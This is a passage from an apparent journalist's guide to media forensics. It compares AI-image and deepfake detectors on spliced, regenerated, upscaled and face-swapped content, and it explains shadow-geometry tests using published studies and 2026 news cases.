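Compression affects these detectors unevenly. PatchCraft had the highest average AUC in the 2026 tests, 0.95, but in the 2024 tests, saving the pictures at JPEG quality 80 cut its AUC on Stable Diffusion 2 edits from 0.98 to 0.66. Another detector, DIMD, stayed at 1.00 after the same compression. But saving SDXL edits at quality 80 in WebP, a format common on websites, cut DIMD's AUC from 0.94 to 0.71.

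None of these detectors can show which part of a picture someone changed. Mareen and colleagues also tested them on spliced edits in 2024, and none could detect the splicing.

### What the whole-image detectors respond to

The Inpainting Exchange study, by Nebioglu and colleagues, examines why spliced edits get past detectors. It uses 30,000 sets of three pictures: a real photograph, a fully regenerated edit of it, and a spliced edit with the same generated content. The photographs show faces, streets, rooms and everyday scenes. The researchers saved all three versions as JPEGs in the same way, so a detector could not tell them apart by file format. Half of the pictures in each test were real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

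| Detector | Accuracy on regenerated edits | Accuracy on spliced edits |
|---|---|---|
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| DIMD | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |

The two commercial services processed 1,000 images each. Hive flagged 83% of the regenerated edits and 10% of the spliced ones. Its published precision implies that it also flagged about 0.6% of the real photographs. An alarm from Hive is therefore strong evidence that AI processed a picture like these. A pass does little to rule out a spliced edit, because Hive passes about 90% of those and about 99% of real photographs.

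To find out what makes a detector flag a picture, the researchers varied the generated content and the background separately. The table gives the results for DIMD, which they call Corvi2023.

| Version of the picture | Selected area | Rest of the picture | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | Original | Original | 1% |
| Real photograph after encoder and decoder only | Rebuilt | Rebuilt | 91% |
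| Regenerated edit with the real content put back | Original | Rebuilt | 88% |
| Fully regenerated edit | Generated | Rebuilt | 89% |
| Spliced edit | Generated | Original | 11% |

The second row matters most for a news desk. Nobody had added, removed or changed anything in those photographs, but the detector flagged nine in ten of them, and DDA flagged 94%. A picture can score high on such a detector just because it went through an AI model's encoder and decoder.

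### Testing the explanation

Nebioglu and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond mostly to the faint change that the decoder leaves across the frame, and hardly at all to the generated content. In support, they found that the encoder and decoder alone account for 97% of the measured difference between the frequency patterns of original and rebuilt backgrounds. DIMD's accuracy also falls as the editor disturbs the background less, from 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92% for SDXL, 88% for a FLUX.1 model and 55% for RePaint, which works directly on pixels and leaves the background unchanged. Four editors are too few to establish an exact relationship, but *TGIF2* reports a similar pattern. FLUX.1 generally kept the unselected areas closer to the original than the older models did, and its edits were harder to catch with whole-image detectors.

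B-Free caught 51% of spliced edits that covered up to 5% of the frame and 99% of those that covered more than 40%. Half of the edits in the study covered no more than about 4% of the picture. Another detector, CLIP 10+, was 56% accurate on whole spliced pictures and 87% accurate when the researchers gave it only the selected area. For these detectors, a single score for the whole frame dilutes the evidence in the generated area.

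*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* seems to contradict the explanation, but its comparison mixes edits of very different sizes. Pandolfini and colleagues tested three detectors trained on wholly generated pictures. The detectors had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60 on regenerated edits and 0.59 to 0.71 on masked edits, in which the tool is supposed to change only the selected area. Several of the tools used for the masked edits changed 56% of the picture on average, while the FLUX.1 and Firefly edits averaged 5.5%. The researchers also list Firefly among the tools that regenerate the whole picture, although the Firefly pictures in the *TGIF* collections are spliced edits.

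A cleaner comparison in the same paper fits this explanation. The best of the three detectors reached an AUC of 0.96 on fully regenerated edits from Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.92 on those from SDXL, but 0.69 on the full *TGIF* collection, which also includes spliced edits.

Nebioglu and colleagues tested too few kinds of detector to call the detection of spliced edits an unsolved problem without qualification. They tested whole-image detectors and ordinary image classifiers, using the classifiers' attention maps to roughly locate the edits. They did not run CAT-Net or TruFor, which find many spliced edits in fresh files. Those localisers might still have struggled, because the researchers saved every picture as a JPEG at the end.

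The researchers also argue that sensor-fingerprint methods fail on spliced edits, since the original background restores the camera's fingerprint. That is true when the whole picture is matched at once, but the block-by-block test can still show that the fingerprint is missing from a generated area if the area is large enough.

Neither *TGIF2* nor the Inpainting Exchange study measures the image editors built into chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these editors don't require the user to select an area, so researchers have no mask to score a localiser against. The published error rates therefore leave out some of the tools a news desk is most likely to encounter.

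### Running both types and reading the disagreement

The two studies fit together in one table. The localiser scores are F1 and the others are accuracy, so only the pattern is comparable.

| | Spliced edit | Fully regenerated edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Localiser** | Often finds the area: CAT-Net 0.89, TruFor 0.75 | Rarely finds it: CAT-Net 0.02, TruFor 0.14 |
| **Whole-image detector** | Mostly misses it: Hive and Sightengine about 55% | Often catches it: Hive 91%, Sightengine 93% |

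Each type is strong where the other is weak, so the examiner should run both on the best copy available. Disagreement between them is normal and helps show what kind of edit to look for.

| Localiser | Whole-image detector | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks one area | Low score | A spliced AI edit, an ordinary splice, a caption or a false mark | Test that area for compression gaps, a second grid or a missing fingerprint |
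| Marks nothing | High score | A regenerated edit, an invented picture or an authentic photograph that someone enhanced with AI | Look for an earlier version and a watermark; do not name a changed area |
| Marks one area | High score | A large spliced edit, an edit by a generator that the localiser knows, or a false alarm from either tool | Check each result separately |
| Marks nothing | Low score | An unaltered picture, a small edit in a compressed copy or an edit by an unfamiliar tool | Report that the tests found nothing, and how often they miss such edits |

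If a localiser marks an area, the examiner can crop it out and run the whole-image detector on the crop. In the Inpainting Exchange study, giving DIMD only the selected area of spliced edits raised its accuracy from 55% to 75%, while Hive's rose only from 55% to 60%. The researchers knew exactly where each edit was, which an examiner does not, and a small crop may produce false alarms. Testing crops of the same size from similar parts of the picture helps. If a wall and an untouched sign also score high, the result for the suspect sign has little value.

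When only the whole-image detector flags a picture, the overlay described earlier becomes the most useful test. Small lettering and faces that nobody had a reason to edit are good places to look for changes. In a close-up that Mareen and colleagues edited with SDXL, the man's teeth, beard and sunglasses changed subtly, although the request was about a pair of skis.

People may notice such damage too. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 people to judge pictures one at a time. The participants recognised 64% of the regenerated edits as edited, but only 56% of the spliced ones. The gap was 15.5 percentage points for portraits and almost zero for indoor scenes without faces, probably because people notice small distortions in a face.

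### Photographs sharpened or enlarged with AI

Detectors can also flag an authentic photograph if someone has used AI to sharpen, enlarge or brighten it. Mareen and colleagues tested enlargement with Real-ESRGAN, a popular AI upscaler, comparing pictures at their original size before and after the treatment. On spliced edits, CAT-Net's average F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.07 after fourfold enlargement, and TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22. Enlargement without AI lowered CAT-Net's score only to 0.73. The upscaler replaces the fine pixel patterns that localisers rely on, so a clean map of an AI-enhanced picture is not evidence that the picture was unedited before enhancement.

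The effect on whole-image detectors varied. PatchCraft's average AUC on regenerated edits fell from 0.95 to about 0.5, B-Free's fell from 0.92 to about 0.85, and SPAI-ITW's rose from 0.65 to about 0.8. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for enhanced authentic photographs. The best evidence is that DIMD flagged 91% of real photographs after they had passed through only the encoder and decoder, though this applies to diffusion tools and may not apply to upscalers such as Real-ESRGAN.

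Enhancement can also invent detail, as AI zoom did with the licence plate described earlier. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction turns one pixel into 16, and the model has to work out their values. Consider two tiny patterns of four pixels:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern A, top row** | 100 | 140 |
| **Pattern A, bottom row** | 140 | 100 |
| **Pattern B, top row** | 140 | 100 |
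| **Pattern B, bottom row** | 100 | 140 |

The dark diagonal leans in opposite directions in patterns A and B, but both patterns average 120. A blurry copy that keeps only that average cannot show which pattern was in the scene, so the upscaler generates a plausible one.

An examiner who has the blurry source can shrink the sharp version to the same size and compare them. A clear mismatch shows that the tool changed something, but a match does not confirm the fine detail, because patterns A and B both match the source when shrunk.

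### Three news cases from late 2026

On 27 September 2026 police arrested several men near RAF Fairford, an air base in England. A post on X that its writer called satire carried a sharp picture of them. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a watermark in it. The picture probably came from a blurry photograph of the arrest that the *Daily Mail* and other media had used. The arrest was real, but the facial features in the sharp version were unreliable, and readers might have matched them to someone who was not there.

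On the night of the US midterm elections, 3 November 2026, Olivia Reingold of *The Free Press* posted a photograph of a woman's accessories from the Michigan campaign event of Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat. Her caption listed Valentino heels and a Chanel bag among the designer items she had seen there. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes had details that do not exist in the real designs, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. Reingold then said that she had used ChatGPT "to brighten and sharpen" a picture of a real woman wearing those items.

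She may be right about the brands, but the processed picture is poor evidence for them, because people recognise a designer bag by its small details and some of the details in the picture were wrong. The unprocessed photograph would be better evidence. A finding that ChatGPT had processed the picture would be correct, but it would not support a headline calling the woman or the event invented.

The third picture, which US congressman Ro Khanna posted on 28 November, shows him watching a football game with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker found a watermark in it too. Khanna said he had used AI to blur some family pictures in the room. He posted another version with those pictures blocked out, and added that an odd-looking vent in the room was real.

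The checker found no watermark in the second version, and Hive rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content. Both results fit Khanna's account, but a missing watermark proves little, and Hive failed to flag most of the spliced edits in the Inpainting Exchange study. The second version is more useful for comparison with the first. Lead Stories printed the two together, so readers could check whether anything besides the family pictures had changed.

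## Test a video for a swapped face

A face swap in a video repeats one edit across hundreds of frames, so an examiner has many chances to catch a fault. But video compression removes much of the fine detail from each frame. Face-swap detectors score very well on laboratory collections and far worse on videos that people share, so a news desk needs to know which traces a detector looks for and when those traces are missing.

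### How software swaps a face

To put a politician's face on another person's body, someone needs pictures of the politician and a video of the other person. Face-swap software then works through the video frame by frame:

1. It detects the face and marks fixed points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth.
2. It aligns the face by rotating and scaling it into a standard square, so that the eyes and mouth always land in the same places.
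3. A neural network generates a new face in that square, with the politician's identity and the other person's expression and pose.
4. The software returns the new face to its original size and angle, adjusts the colour and blends it into the frame.
5. It repeats all this for the next frame.

Each step of a face swap leaves its own cue, and each cue also has innocent causes. The blending step mixes generated and original pixels with a mask M, as in a spliced AI edit, but here M falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the edge of the face. Suppose the camera's noise typically changes a skin pixel by 4 brightness levels, and the generated face has almost no noise. The noise is then 4 outside the mask, 2 where M is 0.5, and close to 0 inside the mask, so it fades across a narrow band around the face.

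| Step | Cue | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and align | The face shifts or flickers slightly between frames | Compression that refreshes the picture at each key frame |
| Generate | A regular pattern in the fine detail | Resizing or sharpening the whole video |
| Return to original size | The face is softer than the ears, hair and collar | Shallow focus, make-up, skin smoothing |
| Blend | Colour, noise or sharpness changes along a border around the face | Beauty filters, hard side light |

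The resolution mismatch is easiest to see in close-ups. If the network generates a face 256 pixels wide and the face in the frame is 600 pixels wide, each generated pixel covers about 5.5 pixels of the frame. Eyelashes and pores blur while the weave of a collar stays sharp. Some tools sharpen the face afterwards, which can make it crisper than the rest of the frame.

Flicker appears because the software places the face separately in each frame. If it misjudges the corner of an eye by two pixels, the whole face shifts. A mole that sits 12 pixels from the nostril in one frame may sit 14 pixels away in the next, even though the person is holding still. Many tools smooth these positions over time, so steady footage doesn't prove that a video is authentic.

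Many networks build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which produces the frequency pattern. This pattern is the least dependable cue in shared videos. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found large differences between the frequency patterns of political fakes from social media and those of laboratory fakes. The authentic pictures in the two groups also differed. The researchers suggest compression, filters and the variety of tools in circulation as explanations.

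### Training on self-blended faces

A detector trained on the output of one swap tool may learn that tool's peculiarities and miss the output of others. Kaede Shiohara and Toshihiko Yamasaki published a way around this in 2022, called self-blending, which uses no swap tool at all. Developers start with one genuine photograph of a face:

1. They make two copies and slightly change the colour, sharpness or position of one.
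2. They draw a mask over the face, distort its outline at random and soften its edge.
3. They use the mask to blend the changed copy into the unchanged one.

If a cheek has a brightness of 150 in the unchanged copy and 154 in the altered one, the values across the edge of the mask might run 150, 151, 152, 153, 154. The result still looks like the same person, but it has a blending border. The detector learns to tell the genuine photograph, labelled "real", from the blend, labelled "fake".

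Both pictures show the same person in the same light against the same background, and neither contains a generator's pattern because no generator was used. The detector therefore has to learn to tell them apart by the border and the small mismatch between the face and its surroundings. Tools that paste a face into existing footage tend to leave both, which is why the training carries over to swap methods the detector has never seen.

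Results on unfamiliar tools support this. *Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) lists detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of 1,000 real and 4,000 manipulated videos, and tested on eight other swap tools. A method that blends real video frames with warped copies of themselves averaged an AUC of 0.94. Effort, which adapts a general-purpose vision model, also reached 0.94, and the best detector in the list reached 0.98, so blending is not the only approach that works well on unseen tools.

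Noise and compression weaken the border around a swapped face. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to recognise manipulated faces in damaged pictures. One team gave its face close-up model less weight than its other models because noise degrades blending edges. Another added self-blended faces to its training data and finished third.

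Self-blending also helps little with fakes that have no border. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested LAA-Net, a detector that learns from blended faces. It had AUCs of 0.85 and 0.79 on two collections of manipulated faces, but only 0.44 and 0.59 on two collections of wholly generated videos with general scenes.

### Fakes that may have no border

People call many things a "deepfake", and only some of them involve a swapped face.

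| Kind of fake | What changes | Blending border |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | The face, usually not the hair, ears or neck | Usually around the face |
| Lip-sync | The mouth and lower face, to match new speech | Often across the cheeks and chin |
| Reenactment | Expressions and head movements, which follow another person's performance | Only if the tool pastes the new face into real footage; a tool that animates one photograph may redraw the whole frame |
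| Wholly generated video | Everything | None |

An examiner who does not know which of these a clip is should not rely on a face-swap detector alone. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) show in *DF26* how badly such detectors do on wholly generated video. They collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and made 2,420 matching clips with seven recent video generators. They then ran nine recent face-forgery detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++.

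The nine detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on Celeb-DF++, a collection of swapped, reenacted and talking faces, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the generated clips. DFD-FCG, which scored highest on Celeb-DF++, had an AUC of 0.50 on the generated clips, no better than chance. A low score from such a detector is therefore not evidence against the use of a video generator. A whole-image detector, or a video detector trained on recent generators, is better for detecting generated clips. Checks of pulse, speech and mannerisms do not depend on a border either.

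### Running the test

1. **Choose the shots.** Cut the video at every edit and test each shot separately. Prefer shots in which the face is large, sharp and well lit. Include any in which the head turns or a hand crosses the face, because the software has most trouble placing the new face there.
2. **Track each face.** Use software that follows every person through the shot and saves each one's face separately. In Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which some faces were manipulated and others were real. The other faces in the shot are useful for comparison, because they went through the same camera and compression.
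3. **Score many frames.** Shykula's team took 32 evenly spaced frames from each five-second clip and averaged the scores. Keep the individual scores as well as the average.
4. **Inspect the high-scoring frames.** View them at full size, together with the frames on either side. Look for the cues in the first table, and for motion blur or a passing microphone that could have caused a false alarm.
5. **Repeat on another copy.** If a high score appears in one download and not in another of similar quality, the processing of that file probably caused it. Run the same test on genuine footage of the same person from the same platform.

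Testing each shot separately matters because a forger may change only a few seconds of a video. Li and colleagues made a test set in which only 20% of the frames in each fake video were forged. Four detectors built for face videos had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.92 on fully forged videos, but only 0.51 to 0.67 on the partly forged ones.

Step 3 also needs a rule for combining the frame scores into one. Suppose that in ten frames of a genuine speech, nine score 0.1 and one, blurred by a quick turn of the head, scores 0.9. The average is 0.18, the median is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9. Using the maximum would catch a brief swap, but here it raises a false alarm.

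*FakeI2V-Bench* compares six rules for combining frame scores into a video score, using twelve detectors built for still pictures. The best rule varied by detector. RINE, for example, had an AUC of 0.71 on single frames. This rose to 0.80 when each video received the score of its least suspicious frame, which prevents stray false alarms from raising the score of a genuine video. Using the variance of the frame scores instead gave an AUC of 0.69. A news desk should use the rule the developer tested and not switch to another because it gives a more interesting answer.

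Flagging a video whenever any frame crosses the threshold is especially likely to cause false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine frames, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of ten frames in 65% of genuine videos (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the real figure is lower, but still above 10%.

### From laboratory collections to circulating videos

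Chandra's team collected material that people had found suspicious enough to check in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists and fact-checkers, and some from posts that X's Community Notes had flagged. The video part has 1,072 real clips and 964 fakes, which include face swaps, lip-syncs and generated scenes.

The table shows laboratory AUCs beside AUCs on this collection. Chandra and colleagues tested GenConViT, FTCN and Styleflow. Gupta and colleagues compared their own model, ConsistencyNet, with Effort and Forensics Adapter on the collection's official test set.

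| Detector | Laboratory material | Laboratory AUC | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Collections its developers used | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN | Collection its developers used | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow | Collections its developers used | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Effort | Eight unseen swap tools | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Forensics Adapter | Eight unseen swap tools | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| ConsistencyNet | Eight unseen swap tools | 0.96 | 0.66 |

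Chandra's team reports that the AUC of open video models fell by 50% on average, but the AUCs in its own table fell by about 41%. Either way, the models retain little useful ability. At its standard threshold, GenConViT caught half of the fake videos and flagged 31% of the real ones.

Unlike a border detector, ConsistencyNet (2026) tests how predictable a clip is. It uses a video model, trained on ordinary footage, to predict the later part of a clip from the earlier part, then measures how far each prediction is from the actual footage. Gupta's team trained the detector on the assumption that manipulated clips would be less predictable.

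Their control experiment only weakly supports that assumption. Averaged over four unfamiliar collections, the AUC was 0.85 without any such rule and 0.89 with the assumption, but it also rose to 0.87 when they trained the detector to expect the opposite.

Paid tools did better on the same videos, but not well enough to settle a case. The best of six commercial models, in its December 2024 version, was 78% accurate and caught 77% of the fakes. Its precision was also 77%, which implies that it flagged about 21% of the real videos. If 10 of every 100 suspect videos are fake, it would flag about 8 of the fakes and 19 of the real videos.

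Chandra's team estimates that human analysts are at least 90% accurate, but bases this on how often two members of the labelling team agreed, and both could have been wrong. The analysts could also search for the original footage, so the figure does not show how well a person can judge a video from the suspect file alone.

### Political deepfakes and paid tools

Lin's team tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents between 2018 and September 2025. The collection also contains memes and simple edits, so the results reflect performance on political material in general, not only swapped faces. The best AUC among 15 academic and government detectors was 0.748 for images and 0.737 for videos.

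The researchers also report each tool's false acceptance rate, the share of fakes that it passed as real. A tool can achieve a low rate by calling almost everything fake. PG-FDD, which had the best AUC on videos, passed only 4.5% of the fakes, but its published accuracy implies that it also flagged 25 of 28 real videos. The researchers counted a video as fake if any of ten frames scored above 0.5, which probably added to the false alarms.

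For the paid tools, the number of real videos each one flagged also follows from its accuracy and false acceptance rate.

| Tool (September 2025) | AUC on videos | Fakes passed as real | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0.78 | 93 of 141 (66%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| AI or Not | 0.59 | 24 of 141 (17%) | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 52 of 141 (37%) | 2 of 32 (6%) |

In this test, a verdict of "fake" from Hive or GPT-5 was fairly informative, but a verdict of "real" was not. Lin and colleagues describe Hive as prone to calling real videos fake, but their figures show that it tended to call fake videos real. They also report 146 fake and 27 real videos, while their error rates fit 141 fake and 32 real. With so few real videos, one or two different verdicts would noticeably change the last column.

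A program that called every video fake would have been right 81.5% of the time, more often than any of the three or Incode, a paid tool built for identity checks. Incode had an AUC of 0.45 and rejected clips without a large enough face.

GPT-5 is a general chatbot model. The researchers suggest that online searches may have helped the paid chatbots. If so, some of GPT-5's success may reflect published fact-checks of well-known fakes, which would not exist for a video that appeared an hour ago.

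Paid tools did much better on still images. Four of nine had AUCs above 0.94, and Reality Defender labeled only 5.5% of the fakes as real. The companies update their products, so a news desk that pays for one should test the current version on its own material.

### Why the scores fall

Low quality alone, including compression, is unlikely to explain the gap, even though most of the political videos were below 720p. Detectors can learn to cope with damaged pictures. The contest that Hopf and colleagues describe used 1,000 face pictures for its final test, half of them real and half swapped or reenacted, with noise, blur, JPEG compression and other damage. The winning team reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.66 for the strongest detectors in the table on circulating videos. The contest result is a best case, because the contestants knew roughly what damage to expect and had seen some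 of the swap methods.

Unfamiliar kinds of fake also explain much of the detectors' poor performance. Shykula's team gave all its clips the same length, resolution and file format, and excluded captions and logos, but detectors still did badly. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, two of the open models were 21% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion generators. After Chandra's team retrained them on part of the collection, the difference shrank to 5%.

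Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector, GenD-PE, on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on videos from Grok Imagine 1.0 and from 0.77 to 0.96 on videos from Google's Veo 3.1, but did not improve on Kling 3.0. Retraining on a different generator, LTX 2.3, lowered the average AUC across all seven generators. More recent training data can therefore help a great deal, but nobody can tell in advance which generators it will help with.

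Part of the gain may come from the retrained detector learning to recognise older footage instead of AI, because the real clips came from existing video collections while the generated clips were new. The same difference in age may explain why Effort had an AUC of only 0.14 on Grok's clips. That is far below chance and means Effort usually rated the generated clips as more authentic than the real ones.

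A third explanation is that laboratory scores were never as meaningful as they looked. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) audited the test collections. They used DINOv3, a model that learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures and that turns each face into a list of numbers. They left the model unchanged and added only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. They trained this classifier on an older collection, Celeb-DF v2, and tested it on Celeb-DF++.

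The simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the best specialised detector and 0.68 to 0.72 for seven others. On AIGVDBench, a collection of wholly generated videos, the same approach with a general video model reached 0.885, and the best specialised detector reached 0.898. If general visual features separate real from fake almost as well as a purpose-built detector does, a high score on that collection is poor evidence that a detector has learned to recognise manipulation.

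Pagon and colleagues also found that the classifier did better on fakes that resembled those it was trained on. A collection with 22 manipulation methods may therefore contain far fewer than 22 that differ much from those used in training.

In the audit, the researchers tried every layer of the general model and reported the one that scored best on the test collection, which inflates the result. With features from another layer, the Celeb-DF++ score fell to 0.48. A general model may also detect real traces of blending, so the audit does not prove that detectors rely on irrelevant shortcuts. The audit also did not measure the effect of compression.

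Retraining a detector on circulating videos helps. When Chandra's team retrained GenConViT on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024 and tested it on the rest, its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 and its accuracy to 75%. Styleflow's AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. The collection includes differently cropped copies of some videos, so a few test clips may have resembled training clips. Before buying a detector, a news desk should ask for its error rates on recent videos from social networks, because scores on laboratory collections predict very little about how it will perform on those videos.

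### Detectors and human viewers

Two studies from 2026 compare detectors with people and seem to disagree. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to 271 people, who rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera". The viewers' average AUC was 0.93, and the best of ten detectors reached 0.72. On swaps made with FaceFusion, a widely available tool, the viewers averaged 0.93 and the best detector reached 0.81.

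The viewers' figure is for a group rather than an individual. Each participant rated 20 of the 320 clips, and the researchers averaged the roughly 17 ratings for each clip. Averaging cancels many individual mistakes. If each of 17 people is right 65% of the time and they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The detectors were also old, published from 2018 to 2023.

Shykula's team measured individual answers in 232 sessions, in which volunteers watched muted five-second clips and called each one real or fake. The volunteers easily spotted fakes made with some face-swap tools but hardly ever spotted those made with others.

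| Swap tool | Share of fakes recognised | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| BlendFace | 80% | 45 |
| FaceFusion | 69% | 188 |
| UniFace | 63% | 41 |
| SimSwap | 50% | 38 |
| InSwapper | 43% | 46 |
| HifiFace | 42% | 48 |

Across Celeb-DF++, the viewers called about a quarter of the real clips fake and about a quarter of the fake clips real. DFD-FCG was wrong 12% of the time on the same collection, at the threshold where its rates of misses and false alarms are equal. A recent detector can therefore be more accurate than a single viewer on familiar kinds of fake.

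When the fakes were wholly generated, viewers recognised 53% of them and 76% of the real clips, an average error of 36%. The best detector, GenD-PE, had the same average error. This comparison slightly favours the detector, because its threshold came from the test clips.

People and detectors often missed different clips. Viewers recognised as fake only 25% of the videos that LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real clip, about as often as they mislabelled real ones. Three detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same videos. Viewers recognised 77% of Grok's clips, but most detectors scored below chance on them.

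A news desk can use both a detector and human viewers. Several colleagues should rate the clip separately, without sound and before they learn the detector's score, with genuine clips of the same speaker mixed in. They should watch the sharpest copy available, because the viewers' AUC in the study by Hasan and colleagues was more than eight points higher on high-resolution clips.

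## Check the scene and the person instead of the pixels

A clip that has passed through several platforms may have lost the noise, compression history and blending border that pixel tests need, but it still shows which way the shadows fall and how the speaker moves. An examiner checking these only needs to be able to locate objects, faces and hands, so a small download or a screenshot may be enough.

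### How shadows point to the light

Light travels in straight lines, so a point in a shadow, the point on the object that casts it and the light source all lie on one line. A photograph keeps straight lines straight, apart from lens distortion. Lines drawn from each shadow tip through the matching point on the object must therefore all meet at the projected position of the light, which is often outside the frame. According to Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013), in *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows*, this rule holds for both the sun and a nearby lamp, and on both uneven and flat ground.

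Suppose a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high. Four people stand between the camera and the sun, so their shadows fall towards the camera. The table gives positions in pixels, measured from the bottom left corner.

| Person | Tip of shadow | Top of head | Horizontal position of the line at height 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (500, 400) | (1,000, 1,600) | 2,000 |
| B | (2,000, 400) | (2,000, 1,600) | 2,000 |
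| C | (3,200, 400) | (2,800, 1,600) | 2,000 |
| D | (1,100, 400) | (1,250, 1,600) | 1,550 |

The lines for A, B and C meet at (2,000, 4,000), which is 1,000 pixels above the top edge. D's line misses that point and crosses theirs at (1,357, 2,457), (2,000, 7,600) and (1,673, 4,982). No single light can cast all four shadows, so if the sun was the only light, D or D's shadow does not belong in the scene.

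Marking errors can close that gap. In this picture the light is three times as far from each shadow tip as the head is. If the examiner marks a head one pixel too far to the side, the line shifts by three pixels at the light, and a one-pixel error the other way at the shadow tip adds two more. An error of e pixels at every mark can therefore move each line by 5e. D's line misses the others by 450 pixels, and errors can move both D's line and the others toward each other, so the test becomes inconclusive when 5e + 5e = 450, or e = 45.

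If the examiner can place every mark to within 44 pixels, the mismatch is real. In a copy 1,000 pixels wide the limit is about 11 pixels, the same share of the frame, so shrinking a picture does little harm to this test. A subtler forgery requires more precise marks. With D's head at (1,380, 1,600), the gap is only 60 pixels and the limit is 6, and an examiner marking a soft shadow edge can easily be off by more than that.

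If the sun is behind the photographer, the examiner extends each line from the object through its shadow, and the lines meet below the middle of the picture. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, advises checking for a meeting point in both directions before calling a set of shadows impossible.

### Using many loose constraints

An examiner often can't tell exactly which point of an object cast a given point of shadow, so Kee and colleagues let the examiner mark a wedge that starts at the shadow point and is wide enough to include every part of the object that could have cast it. A shirt fold that is bright on one side and dark on the other shows which half of the picture plane the light must lie in. A program then searches for a light position that satisfies all the wedges and half-planes. If there is none, it looks for a small group of shadows that are inconsistent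 with each other, which the examiner can show to an editor.

Each constraint alone is weak. In simulations, a randomly placed light had a median probability of 0.73 of satisfying one constraint, 0.25 of satisfying three and 0.01 of satisfying twenty. The program caught 80% of composites when the two lights differed by 100 degrees with 10 constraints, 35 degrees with 20 and 10 degrees with 50. It never flagged an authentic scene in these trials, but the simulated constraints contained no human mistakes. After an hour's training, five people with some photo-editing experience used the program to analyse a test picture. All of them analysed it correctly, in 30 minutes on average, although one used an invalid constraint.

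The test assumes one dominant light. A street at night, a television studio or a room with several lamps can produce inconsistent shadows in an authentic photograph, and an object with two shadows is a sign of more than one light source. Thin cloud can remove the shadows. Strong lens distortion bends the lines, so the examiner should correct it first or widen the wedges.

Consistent shadows are weaker evidence that a picture is authentic than inconsistent shadows are that it was altered. Kee and colleagues rotated an apple in one picture without changing its shadow, and the shadow still passed the test because its wedge of possible light positions was wide. In another picture, they slid a robot's shadow along the rays from the light, and it also passed. A forger who knows the rule can use it to place a shadow correctly. When the shadows are consistent, the examiner can report how many were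 marked and that they fit a single light, but not that the picture is unaltered.

Shadows can also contradict a caption. In 2016 an Indian couple offered photographs stamped 6:25 a.m. as proof that they had reached the summit of Everest. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the shadows suggested a time closer to noon. Nepal's government concluded that the couple had faked the pictures and banned both of them from mountaineering there for ten years.

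### Judging shadows by eye

Nightingale and colleagues showed 102 people computer-generated city scenes, highlighted one lamppost in each and asked whether its shadow agreed with the others. The viewers were right 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They accepted 75% of the correct shadows but caught only 46% of the wrong ones. Nightingale and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Farid and Bravo, in which people almost always noticed shadows running in opposite directions but did little better than chance when both lights were on the same side of the room.

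People did much better in *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026), choosing the correct one of two pictures 91% of the time. But that figure comes from only three students, who saw both pictures side by side. The wrong picture also contained a mirrored object and shadow, which typically turned the shadow by about 153 degrees. A news desk has one picture, and the shadow in it may be off by only 20 degrees, so its staff should draw the lines.

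They should not rely on a chatbot for this judgement either. On the same pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 63% of the time and GPT-5 54%, and the 19 open models averaged 51%. Asking the open models to reason step by step did not help. A chatbot may still be useful for finding shadows to mark, since the better models could describe the direction of a visible shadow.

### Parallel edges and mirrors

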